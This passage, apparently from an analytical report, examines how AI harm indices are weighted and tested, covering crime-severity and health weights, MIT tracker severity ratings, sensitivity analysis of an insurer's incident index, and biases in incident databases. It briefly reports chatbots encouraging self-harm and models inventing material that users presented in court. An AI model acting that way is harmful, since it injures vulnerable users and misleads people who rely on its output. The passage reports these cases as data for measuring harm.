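Principal component analysis is a statistical method that finds the weights that make the index vary as much as possible. When views and shares correlate at 0.7 and fraud correlates with neither, it gives views and shares equal weights and fraud a weight of zero, however many people the fraud hurts. Paruolo and colleagues note that such weights are hard to interpret and explain, and that they were replaced by a simpler method in an index of countries' product market regulation.

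### Sentences as measures of harm

Criminologists have built severity weights from prison sentences. In the Cambridge Crime Harm Index, the weight of an offence is the number of days in prison that English and Welsh sentencing guidelines recommend as a starting point for someone with no previous convictions. Where the starting point is a fine, the weight is the time it would take to earn that amount at the minimum wage. The original index covered around 700 offences, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index (CCHI)*.

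| Offence | Weight in days |
| --- | --- |
| Homicide | 5,475 |
| Rape | 1,825 |
| Robbery | 365 |
| Burglary of a home | 20 |
| Shoplifting | 2 |
| Common assault | 1 |

Sherman and colleagues applied these weights to crimes recorded in 2002/03 and 2011/12. The number of crimes fell by 37%, but the weighted total fell by only 21%, because thefts and burglaries declined more than the most serious violence.

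Heavy weights also magnify changes in reporting. Recorded rapes rose by 3,113 over the period, which added about 5.7 million days to the total. That was more than the total fell because of 192,000 fewer home burglaries. If some of the rise in recorded rapes came from victims becoming more willing to go to the police, the higher reporting rate hid a real improvement.

Sherman and colleagues exclude from the index crimes that come to light only through police work, such as drug possession, because those counts measure enforcement. If the index included them, they point out, crime would appear to rise whenever police made more arrests. The same rule would suit AI harm data well, because counts of account bans and removals also measure enforcement.

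Canada's Crime Severity Index weights each offence by the sentences that courts impose. Statistics Canada multiplies the share of convictions that lead to prison by the average prison sentence in days, using five years of court data. If 40% of people convicted of an offence went to prison for an average of 100 days, its weight would be 40. According to Statistics Canada's *Understanding and using the Crime Severity Index*, murder has a weight of over 8,200, about 280 times that of property theft.

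Sherman and colleagues prefer guidelines because actual sentences also depend on the offender's circumstances and on shifts in media attention. Guidelines also come from a process that a democratic government has approved, which is another advantage. Both methods assume that punishment reflects harm, but the law also punishes intent, so causing serious injury deliberately is a graver offence than causing the same injury carelessly. A bigger problem for AI is that some harms aren't crimes. If a chatbot encourages a suicide and no law makes anyone responsible, there is no sentence to use as a weight.

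### Health, experts and public opinion

Health researchers compare injuries by how much healthy life they destroy. The Global Burden of Disease study gives each condition a disability weight between 0, for full health, and 1, for a state equivalent to death. Researchers derive most of these weights from surveys in which respondents hear descriptions of two people and judge which is healthier. In the study's 2013 weights, mild depression has a weight of 0.145 and severe depression 0.658. A death counts as all the years the person would otherwise have lived, so the death of someone with 65 years left counts as much as about 99 years of severe depression.

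Disability weights can compare psychological and physical injuries without requiring a court case or an offender. To use them for deepfakes, an analyst would need to know how many victims became depressed, how badly and for how long, and how many would have been depressed anyway. The method also assumes that harm is loss of health, so stolen savings and public humiliation count only if they make someone ill.

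Expert panels can cover a wider range of harms. In 2010, the psychopharmacologist David Nutt and two colleagues published a British panel's scores for 20 drugs on 16 criteria, such as deaths, family breakdown and crime. The most harmful drug on each criterion scored 100. The panel weighted the criteria by comparing how much the difference between 0 and 100 mattered on each one. Alcohol had the highest overall score at 72, followed by heroin at 55 and crack cocaine at 54.

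The question behind these weights is good because it makes experts compare definite amounts of harm instead of rating "importance" in general. The result still depends on whose harm counts. Harm to others accounted for 46 of alcohol's 72 points. Alcohol scored 26 on harm to users alone, below heroin at 34 and crack at 37. Its score also partly reflects how many people drink, so multiplying it by the number of drinkers would count alcohol's popularity twice. A panel rating types of AI harm would have to say whether it was judging the harm from a single event or from a whole year.

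Surveys replace the experts' judgement with the public's. Sherman and colleagues describe a large American survey, published in 1985, in which the most serious crime scored 72.1 and the least serious 0.2, a ratio of 360. In 2021, Jiang and colleagues surveyed about 1,700 internet users in eight countries about the severity of online content. Perceived severity rose roughly exponentially from the mildest content to the worst, and it differed between countries. The designers of an international index would therefore have to choose between national weights, which make countries harder to compare, and common weights, which some countries' users would reject. Survey weights are also reliable only if respondents know what a harm does to its victims, which is doubtful for new kinds of abuse.

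The way experts are asked to weight harms can limit the weights they give. Some index builders give each expert 100 tokens to divide among the components. If there are five components and each must get at least one token, no component can count more than 96 times as much as another. Court officials in Pennsylvania use a scale that scores murder 14 and a minor misdemeanour 1, a range that Sherman and colleagues consider too narrow.

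These differences can determine whether measured harm rises or falls. Suppose AI contributes to 10 deaths and 10,000 minor frauds in one year, then to 12 deaths and 8,000 minor frauds in the next. The table gives each fraud the same weight as the lesser offence in each scheme.

| Source of the ratio | Comparison | Ratio | Change in total harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pennsylvania scale | Murder and a minor misdemeanour | 14 | Down 19% |
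| Canadian courts | Murder and property theft | 280 | Down 11% |
| American public survey | Most and least serious crimes | 360 | Down 9% |
| English and Welsh guidelines | Homicide and shoplifting | About 2,700 | Up 9% |

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing murder with different offences. For example, the Cambridge index gives theft from a person 20 days, which makes homicide 274 times as serious as that theft, close to the Canadian ratio. In the example, the total rises only if one death counts for more than 1,000 minor frauds. A reader with a view on that can interpret the data without accepting any of the four schemes.

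### When severity is only a rank

Many datasets rate severity on a scale such as 1 to 4, where the numbers show only the order of the levels. Comparisons of average severity can therefore depend on how the levels are numbered. Suppose platform A has two incidents of severity 3, while platform B has one of severity 1 and one of severity 4. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so A looks worse. Relabelling the top level as 10 preserves the order but raises B's average to 5.5, so B looks worse.

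The order of the levels is enough to settle some comparisons. One platform's incidents are worse than another's under every possible labelling if the share reaching each level or higher is never smaller than the other platform's, and is larger for at least one level. Here, all of A's incidents reach level 3, compared with half of B's, but half of B's reach level 4 and none of A's do. The order can't settle this comparison, so someone has to decide how much worse level 4 is than level 3.

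The largest set of such ratings for AI comes from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates entries in the AI Incident Database. An export from June 2026 contained 1,498 incidents and 44,940 ratings. Each incident had a rating for each of ten types of harm, including physical, financial, environmental and privacy harm, along each of three pathways. "Direct" ratings cover harm that the incident itself caused, "indirect" ratings cover secondary harm, and "inferred" ratings cover further harm that the rater deduces from the reports.

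*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes using a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, to rate the severity of harms in incident reports. The model first summarises the reports and lists the harms. In a separate request, it rates each harm from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to mistakes. The scale runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), although the export also contains zeros. Mylius does not claim that a level means the same thing for different types of harm, so a 4 for privacy is not necessarily as bad as a 4 for physical injury.

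Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a more formal test in which two experts independently rated ten harm types for each of ten incidents. It measured their agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2 O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2 E_{ij}}$$

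$O_{ij}$ is the share of items that one expert rated $i$ and the other $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share that chance would produce. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The experts' kappa was 0.31, so their squared disagreements were 69% as large as chance would produce.

Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most items, if nearly every item gets the same rating. Most types of harm are negligible in most incidents, so the experts may have agreed more often than 0.31 suggests. That value still indicates that they often disagreed about harms above negligible, which matter most to a severity index. Ten incidents are also too few to estimate agreement precisely.

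Several language models agreed with the experts' joint ratings at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* likewise describes its current system as comparable to two independent experts. Matching the agreement between experts is a low standard when they agree so little. The models also had an easier test than the experts did, because they were compared with ratings the experts had settled on after discussing their disagreements, which are probably more accurate than either expert's own. One model, Claude Opus 4.6, gave the same classification 94% of the time when asked repeatedly, but it could be repeating the same mistakes.

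The scale has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse, bringing it to 13 types of harm. The ten-type export therefore had no separate category for psychological harm, one of the main ways deepfakes hurt people.

### Average rank under another name

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score called AIH that ranks types of harm using only the order of severity levels. The researchers applied it to 816 expert annotations of incidents from AIAAIC, another public repository. Those annotations recorded who was harmed but not how badly, so the researchers ranked harm to nine affected groups from least severe (artists) to most severe (the general public), with vulnerable groups seventh and government eighth.

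For each type of harm, let $f_j$ be the share of annotations for the group with rank $j$, and let $M$ be the number of ranks. AIH is the area under a curve that plots severity rank, divided by $M$, against the cumulative share of annotations. Adding up the pieces of that area gives

$$AIH = \sum_{j=1}^{M} f_j\,\frac{2j-1}{2M} = \frac{\bar{r} - 0.5}{M}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average rank. AIH is therefore the average rank on a different scale, and it treats every step between ranks as equal. Relabelling the top level as 10 can't change it, because it replaces all labels with ranks. But splitting or merging levels can, so the arbitrary choice has moved from the labels to the number of levels. On a four-level scale, AIH ranks platform A above platform B, just as the plain average did. If a new scale adds six unused levels between 3 and 4, AIH ranks B above A.

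Political and economic harm had the highest AIH, 0.85, followed by physical and psychological harm at 0.73. Financial and business harm had the lowest, 0.51. Political and economic harm ranks first largely because it tends to affect the general public and government, the two groups at the top of the list. Reversing the list would change each score to 1 minus its current value, so political and economic harm would score 0.15 and come last.

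Vei and colleagues present their ordering of groups as an illustration that users can change. They tested it by randomly swapping neighbouring groups up to five times, and the ranking of harms barely changed. Such small changes don't test the main assumption, that harm to the general public is worse than harm to vulnerable groups or workers. But their calculation of extremes shows that the score for political harm could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.86 depending on the order of the groups, and the chosen order puts it almost at the maximum.

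### Whether concentration shows what to fix first

Giudici, Sarabia and Vei's *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) ranks the MIT tracker's ten types of harm by concentration. Economists use Lorenz curves to show how unequally people share income, and the Gini index to summarise that inequality in one number. A Lorenz zonoid extends the curve to several variables, which here are the direct, indirect and inferred pathways.

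For each type of harm, the researchers make a table with five rows for severity levels 1 to 5 and three columns for the pathways. Each cell contains the number of incidents with that rating. One of their measures, the relative distance-Gini, compares every pair of rows:

$$R_D = \frac{1}{2dn^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sqrt{\sum_{s=1}^{d}\frac{(a_{is}-a_{js})^2}{\bar{a}_s^2}}$$

Here $n$ is 5, $d$ is 3, $a_{is}$ is the number of incidents at level $i$ on pathway $s$, and $\bar{a}_s$ is the average of column $s$. If every level has the same number of incidents, $R_D$ is 0.

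The measure does not depend on which level the incidents are at. Suppose every incident has the same rating on all three pathways. After division by the column averages, one row contains three fives and the other four contain zeros. The distance between the nonzero row and each of the others is √75, or 8.66, and counting each pair in both directions gives eight such distances. The result is 8 × 8.66 / 150 = 0.462, whether every incident is negligible or catastrophic.

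Environmental harm ranks first at 0.461, almost exactly the value it would have if every incident were rated at the same level, in this case "negligible". The MIT AI Risk Initiative notes that only one incident in its tracker has a direct environmental rating above 1.

The other types of harm follow the same pattern. The average ratings in the table below are converted from Giudici and colleagues' published direct AIH scores using the AIH formula. The last column is their second measure of concentration, the volume-Gini.

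| Type of harm | Average direct rating | Volume-Gini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Environmental | 1.00 | 0.658 |
| Infrastructure | 1.01 | 0.656 |
| Property | 1.06 | 0.643 |
| Physical | 1.14 | 0.626 |
| Democracy | 1.14 | 0.600 |
| Differential treatment | 1.33 | 0.554 |
| Financial | 1.34 | 0.542 |
| Privacy | 1.37 | 0.537 |
| Civil rights | 1.40 | 0.525 |
| Malicious content | 1.65 | 0.499 |

Ranking the types of harm by concentration gives the exact reverse of ranking them by direct severity, though physical harm and democracy differ only in the third decimal place. Giudici and colleagues warn that high concentration doesn't by itself mean that a type of harm is more severe, prevalent or socially important, but they suggest that the most concentrated types may deserve closer examination when governments or companies set priorities. These data don't support that suggestion, because the most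 concentrated types are mostly those for which the tracker recorded hardly any harm.

Ranking harms by average severity would not solve the problem either. The tracker rates every incident on every type of harm and uses "negligible" even when no harm of that type was reported, so the average mixes how often a harm occurs with how bad it is. If 20 of the 1,498 incidents caused catastrophic physical harm and the rest caused none, the average physical rating would be 1.05. If 300 caused level 2 privacy harm and the rest caused none, the average privacy rating would be 1.20, and privacy harm would rank above physical harm.

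The number of incidents at each level is more useful. For direct financial harm, the export has 1,166 incidents at level 1 and ten at level 5. Those ten are a sensible place to start an investigation, although they are reported cases and may not represent financial harm in general. A funder choosing between them and 20 catastrophic physical injuries would still have to decide how to weigh money against injury, because the tracker's levels don't provide that weighting.

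## Checking how far an index depends on its builders' choices

Builders of a harm index must choose which signals to include and how to scale, weight and average them. Others could reasonably choose differently, so a published index is one of many that the same data could have produced. Uncertainty analysis calculates these alternatives and measures how widely they differ, while sensitivity analysis finds which choices cause most of the difference. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) found that researchers often confuse the two, and that many published analyses test only a small part of the possible combinations.

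### Varying the choices together

The OECD handbook describes a procedure for uncertainty analysis that works like this:

1. List the choices that builders could make differently, with the options for each.
2. Give each option a probability, for example by treating all options as equally likely.
3. Pick one option at random for every choice and calculate the index.
4. Repeat this many times and report the spread of the results.

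When there are only a few combinations of choices, an analyst can calculate the index for all of them. In the two-quarter deepfake example, the analysts could disagree about what removals mean and how to average the ratios. The table shows estimated harm in the second quarter relative to the first.

| | Removals as harm | Removals left out | Removals as protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean, first quarter as base | 1.65 | 1.20 | 0.98 |
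| Arithmetic mean, second quarter as base | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Geometric mean | 1.40 | 1.09 | 0.81 |

The results range from a fall of 33% to a rise of 65%. Five show a rise, three a fall and one no change, so the index can't establish even the direction of change.

To find out which choice matters more, the analyst applies the formula for a signal's importance to each choice instead. The result is called a first-order sensitivity index:

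$$S_i = \frac{V(E[Y \mid X_i])}{V(Y)}$$

Here $Y$ is the value of the harm index, $X_i$ is the option taken for choice $i$, and $E[Y \mid X_i]$ is the average of $Y$ across all combinations of options that include that one.

The averages of the three columns are 1.42, 1.10 and 0.82, and their variance is 0.060. The variance of all nine results is 0.079, so the index for the treatment of removals is 0.76. The same calculation with the rows gives 0.22 for the method of averaging. Agreeing on what removals mean would therefore eliminate about three quarters of the variance, and agreeing on how to average would eliminate less than a quarter. The remaining 2% comes from interaction, where the effect of one choice depends on the other.

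Interactions can be much larger. The handbook recalculated its technology ranking of 23 countries while varying the scaling, the weighting method, the experts who set the weights, the aggregation method and whether to drop an indicator. Countries moved by almost three places on average from their original ranks. The first-order indices for this average shift added up to only 0.50, so interactions caused half of its variance. A total-effect index includes them:

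$$S_{Ti} = 1 - \frac{V(E[Y \mid X_{\sim i}])}{V(Y)}$$

$X_{\sim i}$ stands for all the choices except $i$. The weighting method had a first-order index of 0.04 but a total effect of 0.33, so it mattered mainly in combination with other choices. Scaling had a total effect of only 0.01, so the choice of scaling method had little effect on the average shift.

Many analysts instead change one choice at a time and return to the original settings before changing the next. This can't reveal interactions between choices, and when there are many choices, it tests only a small share of the possible combinations. Saltelli and colleagues calculate that with ten choices that can each vary over a range, it leaves more than 99.75% of the combinations unexplored.

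*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which scores AI governance in 135 countries, had a more thorough check. Its auditors tested the ranking with 47 combinations of methods, most of which combined one of seven scaling methods, one of three sets of weights and one of two kinds of average. A separate test compared the ranking with and without estimates for missing data. Most countries' ranks barely changed, but Palestine and Antigua and Barbuda each moved by ten or more places. Palestine lacked data for eight of the 15 indicators from outside sources, and Antigua and Barbuda lacked data for five.

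Even a thorough analysis covers only the choices that someone thought to vary. If both analysts in the deepfake example leave out removals, no method of averaging shows a fall in harm. That agreement offers little reassurance because it depends entirely on user reports, which the new button had probably inflated.

### An incident index for insurers

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, applies a sensitivity test to real AI data. Cristian Trout of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company led the report, and the company's analysts built the index. According to Fortune (2025), the company is building insurance, audits and certification for AI agents, so evidence that AI is becoming more reliable would help its business. But the analysts publish a long list of their index's weaknesses.

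They wanted something like the number of road deaths per mile driven, but for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They built one index of incidents and another of usage, covering 2023 to 2025, and divided the first by the second. The incident index has four series:

| Series | What it counts | Data for 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident entries | Entries in the AI Incident Database that involve generative or frontier AI | Available |
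| OpenAI disclosures | Average of notices received under the EU's DSA, moderation actions on OpenAI's own initiative, and items reported to NCMEC | Missing for notices and moderation actions |
| Anthropic disclosures | Average of banned accounts and items reported to NCMEC | Missing for bans, zero for items reported |
| Lawsuits | Suits filed over generative or frontier AI, 173 in the three years | Available |

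The analysts divided each series by its 2023 value and took a simple mean. This works for incident entries and lawsuits, but Anthropic's series has no usable 2023 value, and OpenAI's has one for only part of the series. The analysts say they filled some gaps by projecting later figures backwards and left other data out of the 2023 normalisation. They don't explain how they put the incomplete series on the same scale as the others.

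The analysts also excluded a bulk action that made up more than 80% of OpenAI's own-initiative moderation in 2024. They attribute this action to OpenAI removing links to shared conversations when it dropped a feature that made them discoverable. But the news article they cite is from August 2025, so that event can't explain actions taken in 2024. OpenAI's 2024 transparency report lists disabling such links among its ordinary enforcement measures, so the analysts may have excluded some genuine moderation.

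The exclusion probably works against their conclusion. Removing more than four fifths of the 2024 actions makes the ratio of 2025 to 2024 actions more than five times as high, which makes incidents appear to grow faster. Still, this choice could have a large effect, and the sensitivity test didn't vary it.

### The 45 variants

The test consisted of leaving out one or two series at a time and recalculating the result.

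| | 2025 level relative to 2023 | Range when one series is left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident index | 3.77 times | 2.54 to 5.94 times |
| Usage index | 19.26 times | 15.13 to 33.58 times |
| Incidents per unit of usage | 19.6% | 11.2% to 30.9% |

The incident index nearly quadrupled, but usage grew so much faster that the ratio of the index to usage fell by about 80%. Nine variants each leave out one series, and 36 each leave out two. The ratio falls in 44 of the 45 variants, so the analysts conclude that no single source or pair of sources accounts for the decline.

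In the one exception, the analysts left out both incident entries and lawsuits. The incident index then reaches 145.8 times its 2023 level, and the ratio rises to more than seven times its 2023 level. The analysts attribute this mainly to missing 2023 data and rightly do not treat it as a credible estimate. Some company counts started very low and then rose steeply. OpenAI reported 3,252 items to NCMEC in the first half of 2024 and 74,559 in the first half of 2025, a 23-fold rise. The number of reports, as opposed to items, rose 79-fold, from 947 to 75,027. Growth has since slowed, with OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* listing 126,226 items for the first half of 2026.

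But the missing data may affect the other variants too. Four series with a mean of 3.77 add up to 15.08, so the mean of any three can't be more than 5.03, even if the fourth is zero. Yet the index rises to 5.94 when incident entries are left out, so leaving out a series must also have changed how the remaining ones entered the index. The usage index has the same problem. Given its weights, removing ChatGPT's weekly users could raise it to at most 23.1, but the published figure is 33.58.

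The 44 variants that agree all include incident entries, lawsuits or both, so they are also not independent pieces of evidence. The only variant without either shows the opposite result, and its company disclosures can't be used to confirm the fall because they lack a proper starting point.

The two complete series support the narrower finding that public records of AI incidents grew much more slowly than AI usage. Incident entries grew about 2.2-fold and lawsuits about threefold, while every version of the usage index that leaves out one series grew at least 15-fold. Dividing either series by any of those usage figures gives a ratio that falls to between 6% and 20% of its 2023 level. No reasonable choice of average would change this finding, but it doesn't show whether AI became more reliable.

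### A bias that the series share

Leaving out a series shows whether the result depends on that series. It doesn't reveal a bias that affects the remaining series in the same way. Let $R$ be the number of recorded incidents, $U$ usage, $h$ the true number of incidents per unit of usage and $c$ the share of incidents that someone records. Then $R = chU$, and the change in the ratio is

$$\frac{R_{2025}/U_{2025}}{R_{2023}/U_{2023}} = \frac{c_{2025}}{c_{2023}} \times \frac{h_{2025}}{h_{2023}}$$

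The 19.6% result could mean that AI went wrong a fifth as often per use. It could also mean that AI went wrong just as often, but the share of incidents recorded fell from, say, 10% to 2%. Or the rate of incidents per use and the share recorded could each have fallen to 44% of their earlier levels.

A large fall in the recorded share is plausible. If people use chatbots 19 times as much, journalists can't cover 19 times as many failures, and a failure that was news in 2023 may be too ordinary to report in 2025. The analysts suspect that growing underreporting in the incident database heavily outweighs greater press attention. Lawsuits may have a similar bias, because suing takes time and lawyers can take on only a limited number of cases. If both series miss a growing share of incidents, leaving out either one still produces a fall. Leaving out both produces the unusable 145.8.

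The analysts argue that some biases make their finding conservative. Companies that invest in detection find more violations, and their disclosures include attempts they stopped. Both could make incidents appear to grow faster than they did. This is a good argument about the company series, but the fall in the ratio depends on the public series.

The only comparison that takes incidents and usage from the same provider shows a much smaller fall. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's disclosures series grew 5.1-fold and daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of disclosures to messages fell by only 12.5%, whereas the main result implies an average fall of about 56% a year. Better detection could be hiding a larger improvement, as the analysts suggest. For example, if OpenAI caught a 50% larger share of violations in 2025 than in 2024, violations per message fell by 42%.

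Detection did change. OpenAI announced a partnership in April 2024 to scan uploads for child abuse material, and introduced a more accurate moderation model that September. But other changes make even the 87.5% hard to interpret:

- The 2024 DSA figures start on 17 February, while those for 2025 cover the whole year. If the analysts didn't adjust for this, correcting it could lower the ratio to as little as 76%.
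- The 2025 figures include the video generator Sora, which the 2024 report doesn't list among its services.
- The 2025 figures count warnings as suspensions and can include several actions for one item. If the 2024 figures didn't, some of the growth came from a change in counting.
- The DSA figures cover only the EU, while the messages come from users worldwide.

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* itself warns that the data may not be directly comparable between reporting periods.

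The insurance report's main text calls the fall "robust to sensitivity tests", but adds that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions. Its appendix describes the incident index's construct validity as weak. This is the more important judgement, because the variants tested combine different series but all assume that incident entries, bans and lawsuits measure the same thing.

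A full analysis would vary more than the index's composition. Paruolo and colleagues also list alternative weights, aggregation methods and ways of filling in missing values. For the incident index, the analysts could have varied all of these together with the starting year and the treatment of the bulk action. Starting in 2024 would be especially informative because more of the company data would have a real base value. But no combination of these choices would show whether the public records had missed a growing share of incidents.

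### What the denominator does

Recorded incidents rose, so the ratio fell only because usage rose 19-fold. The usage index combines monthly users of Google's Gemini, weekly users of ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, the number of tokens (small units of text or other data) that models process, and business spending on access to models, with the spending counted twice.

Some measures of AI use, such as token counts, can rise without creating more opportunities for harm. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, so they can use many times more tokens for the same question. If a model uses ten times as many tokens per answer and gives harmful answers just as often, incidents per token fall by 90%. The analysts acknowledge that reasoning models and Google's use of AI in ordinary searches both inflate the token count.

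The denominator also includes activity that accounts for few of the recorded incidents. The analysts say most incidents in their index involve consumers, but business spending, which grew 25-fold, has the largest weight in the usage index. Dividing incident entries by business spending alone gives a ratio of 8.7%, and dividing lawsuits by it gives 12.1%. Both ratios are lower than the main result, but they mostly compare harm to consumers with purchases by companies.

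Suppose consumer use and consumer incidents both quadruple, while business use grows 25-fold and causes no recorded incidents. A usage index that weights the two kinds of use equally rises 14.5-fold, so incidents per unit of usage fall to 28% of their earlier level, even though consumers are as likely to be harmed each time they use AI as before. Dividing consumer incidents by consumer use alone would have shown no change.

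## What current dashboards can and cannot support

In late 2026, the main public sources of evidence are incident databases, which depend on the news, and companies' reports on their own enforcement. Evidence too weak for an index can still support a narrower claim. For example, one well-documented database entry can show that a chatbot failed in a particular way, even though the database's growth can't show that AI became more dangerous per use.

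The sizes in this table come from the websites of the AI Incident Database, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* and the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

| Database | How entries arise | Latest size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Database | People submit articles and documents, which editors group into incidents | Entry numbers had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026 |
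| OECD monitor | Software sorts news stories every day | About 19,565 incidents and hazards on 3 December 2026 |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | A language model classifies entries from the AI Incident Database | 1,600 incidents in November 2026 |

The OECD monitor is more than ten times the size of the AI Incident Database, largely because of how it selects and groups stories.

### How a news story becomes an entry

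The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions to it, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, though some run searches. Editors then decide which articles describe the same incident, so the number of entries depends partly on how much time a small group of people has.

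The MIT tracker adds no incidents of its own, so it has the same gaps as the database. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that fraud and scams' share of incidents grew each year from 2021 to 2025, but asks readers to treat such trends as indicative.

The OECD monitor relies on Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes what happens next:

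1. Language models sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. A hazard is something that could plausibly lead to harm.
2. The models classify the individual articles in the same way, and the event takes the most common label.
3. Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar existing entries and decides whether to merge them.

The OECD's description of the site as a "media discourse monitor" is fair. On 3 December, the monitor listed six hazards and three incidents dated the previous day. One hazard was Elon Musk's warning that AI could cause human extinction, with "Physical (death)" as the type of harm. Another was the Greek prime minister's advice to students about deepfakes. The incidents were a lawsuit over scraped product data, a cyberattack on an internet provider, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which dates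 from 2025 but had returned to the news.

Long-running stories create duplicate events in the monitor. The software adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that it is likely to treat later ones as a separate event. Court cases usually produce articles for much longer than four days. The monitor also contains composite stories, which describe a pattern across many cases instead of a single event.

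Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, a nearly tenfold rise. After they removed duplicates and composite stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

Even when entries describe distinct events, each adds one to the total regardless of how much harm occurred. In the AI Incident Database, entry 1824 covers a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people, and entry 1825 covers a self-driving bus in Japan that hit a stone wall without injuring anyone.

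### Why the number of entries changes

The AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, up from 108 between November 2025 and January 2026. But Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns that clusters of entries partly reflect what the editors were researching. After seeing reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched local coverage and worked backwards. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, including 14 of the 25 about political influence. A chart of these entries by country would make AI propaganda look unusually concentrated in Kosovo.

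Many new entries also describe old events. Of the 119 dated entries numbered 1471 to 1592, 47 have dates before 2026 and only 41 between May and July 2026.

These late additions change totals that people have already quoted. TechRound (2026) reported that the database logged 346 cases in 2025 and described this as a new level of recorded harm. Between May and July 2026, editors added at least 37 incidents dated 2025. If that total counts incidents by the date they happened, those additions alone raise it by 11%.

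The OECD also changed its method in November 2024, when it replaced older machine-learning techniques with language models, and it is still reclassifying earlier entries. A chart that crosses that date may therefore mix two methods. Even the current rate of new entries is unclear, because the OECD's methodology page gives both "around 10" and "on average 30" new incidents and hazards a day. The monitor's total was about 17,629 in mid-September and grew by about 24 a day until early December, though some of that growth could come from the reclassification.

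*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports Atherton's view that the rise in entries partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. The OECD's website allows for this by showing incidents and hazards as a percentage of all AI news events, and notes that the percentage has fallen. But a doubling of news about AI companies' stock prices would lower that percentage without making anyone safer. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) uses such percentages more suitably, to track how media attention moves among 14 themes.

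*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) attempts a fuller correction with a model that estimates how long reports take to appear and scales up recent counts to include those still to come, a technique called nowcasting. For example, if 60% of incidents are usually reported within three months, 60 reports at three months imply a final total of about 100. The model also uses exposure estimates, and Google search data as a measure of public attention.

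The corrections for delay and attention can both go wrong. A deliberate effort to find old cases, such as Atherton's, changes the usual delay. People may search for deepfake scams because there are more of them, so adjusting for searches could remove part of a real increase.

Most harms never reach a database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass first. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and report it, and then the report has to be picked up by the database and fall within its scope. If each filter let through half of the harms that reached it, fewer than 2% would be entered. If one filter then let through 75% instead of 50%, entries would increase by half with no change in harm.

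Victims often have little control over these steps. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from three databases. All of them had come through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none included a child's own account.

### What a study of 499 incidents can show

Li and colleagues used the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, whose entries people review by hand. They left out the OECD monitor because software curates it and it defines incidents more broadly. Two researchers coded 499 generative AI incidents for who was harmed, how, and what went wrong, and resolved every disagreement through discussion.

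Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents (40%), more than any other cause. False statements by models contributed to 56, and failed safety guardrails contributed to 13. Most incidents harmed people who hadn't used the AI system, such as the subjects of deepfakes.

These figures describe reported incidents, and the pattern among all harms could be very different. Suppose 90% of harms fall on users, but journalists report one in 1,000 of those and one in 50 of the harms to other people. Out of 100,000 harms, they would report 90 that fell on users and 200 that fell on others, so harms to others would make up 69% of the entries. The low figure for guardrails may have a similar cause. A reporter who sees a deepfake often can't find out which tool made it, let alone whether a safety filter failed.

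Velázquez and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their earlier review of 639 reports about AI of all kinds. Most incidents harmed the person using the system, and most were not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences between generative and older AI, which is plausible because deepfakes account for much of the malicious use in their sample. But the earlier review used language models to classify its reports, so some of the contrast could come from the method.

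The study provides better evidence about how harm happens. Its cases of false AI output harming people's rights nearly all involved lawyers or others presenting invented material in court. For this harm to occur, the model had to invent something and the user had to fail to check it. The study also found that every known tool behind a deepfake pornography incident was built on an open-source model. These findings don't depend on the sample being representative, although the one about deepfakes might not hold for the unknown tools.

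A 2024 study by Google DeepMind and partners classified about 200 reported cases of misuse from January 2023 to March 2024 and found that most required little technical skill. The study is now mostly of historical interest because it predates AI agents that can carry out much of a cyberattack. It also relied on media reports, so it can't independently confirm Li and colleagues' finding that deliberate misuse is common.

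### What AI companies disclose

Companies publish both counts and case reports. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for the first half of 2026, 69% more than in the first half of 2025. OpenAI says that several reports may concern the same user or item and that follow-up reports are included, so the total isn't a count of offenders, images or children. Anthropic's published counts of banned accounts and of items reported to NCMEC have the same limitation.

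Google's violative view rate for YouTube doesn't separate AI-generated videos from the rest. Some platforms' Digital Services Act reports still differ widely from the EU's database.

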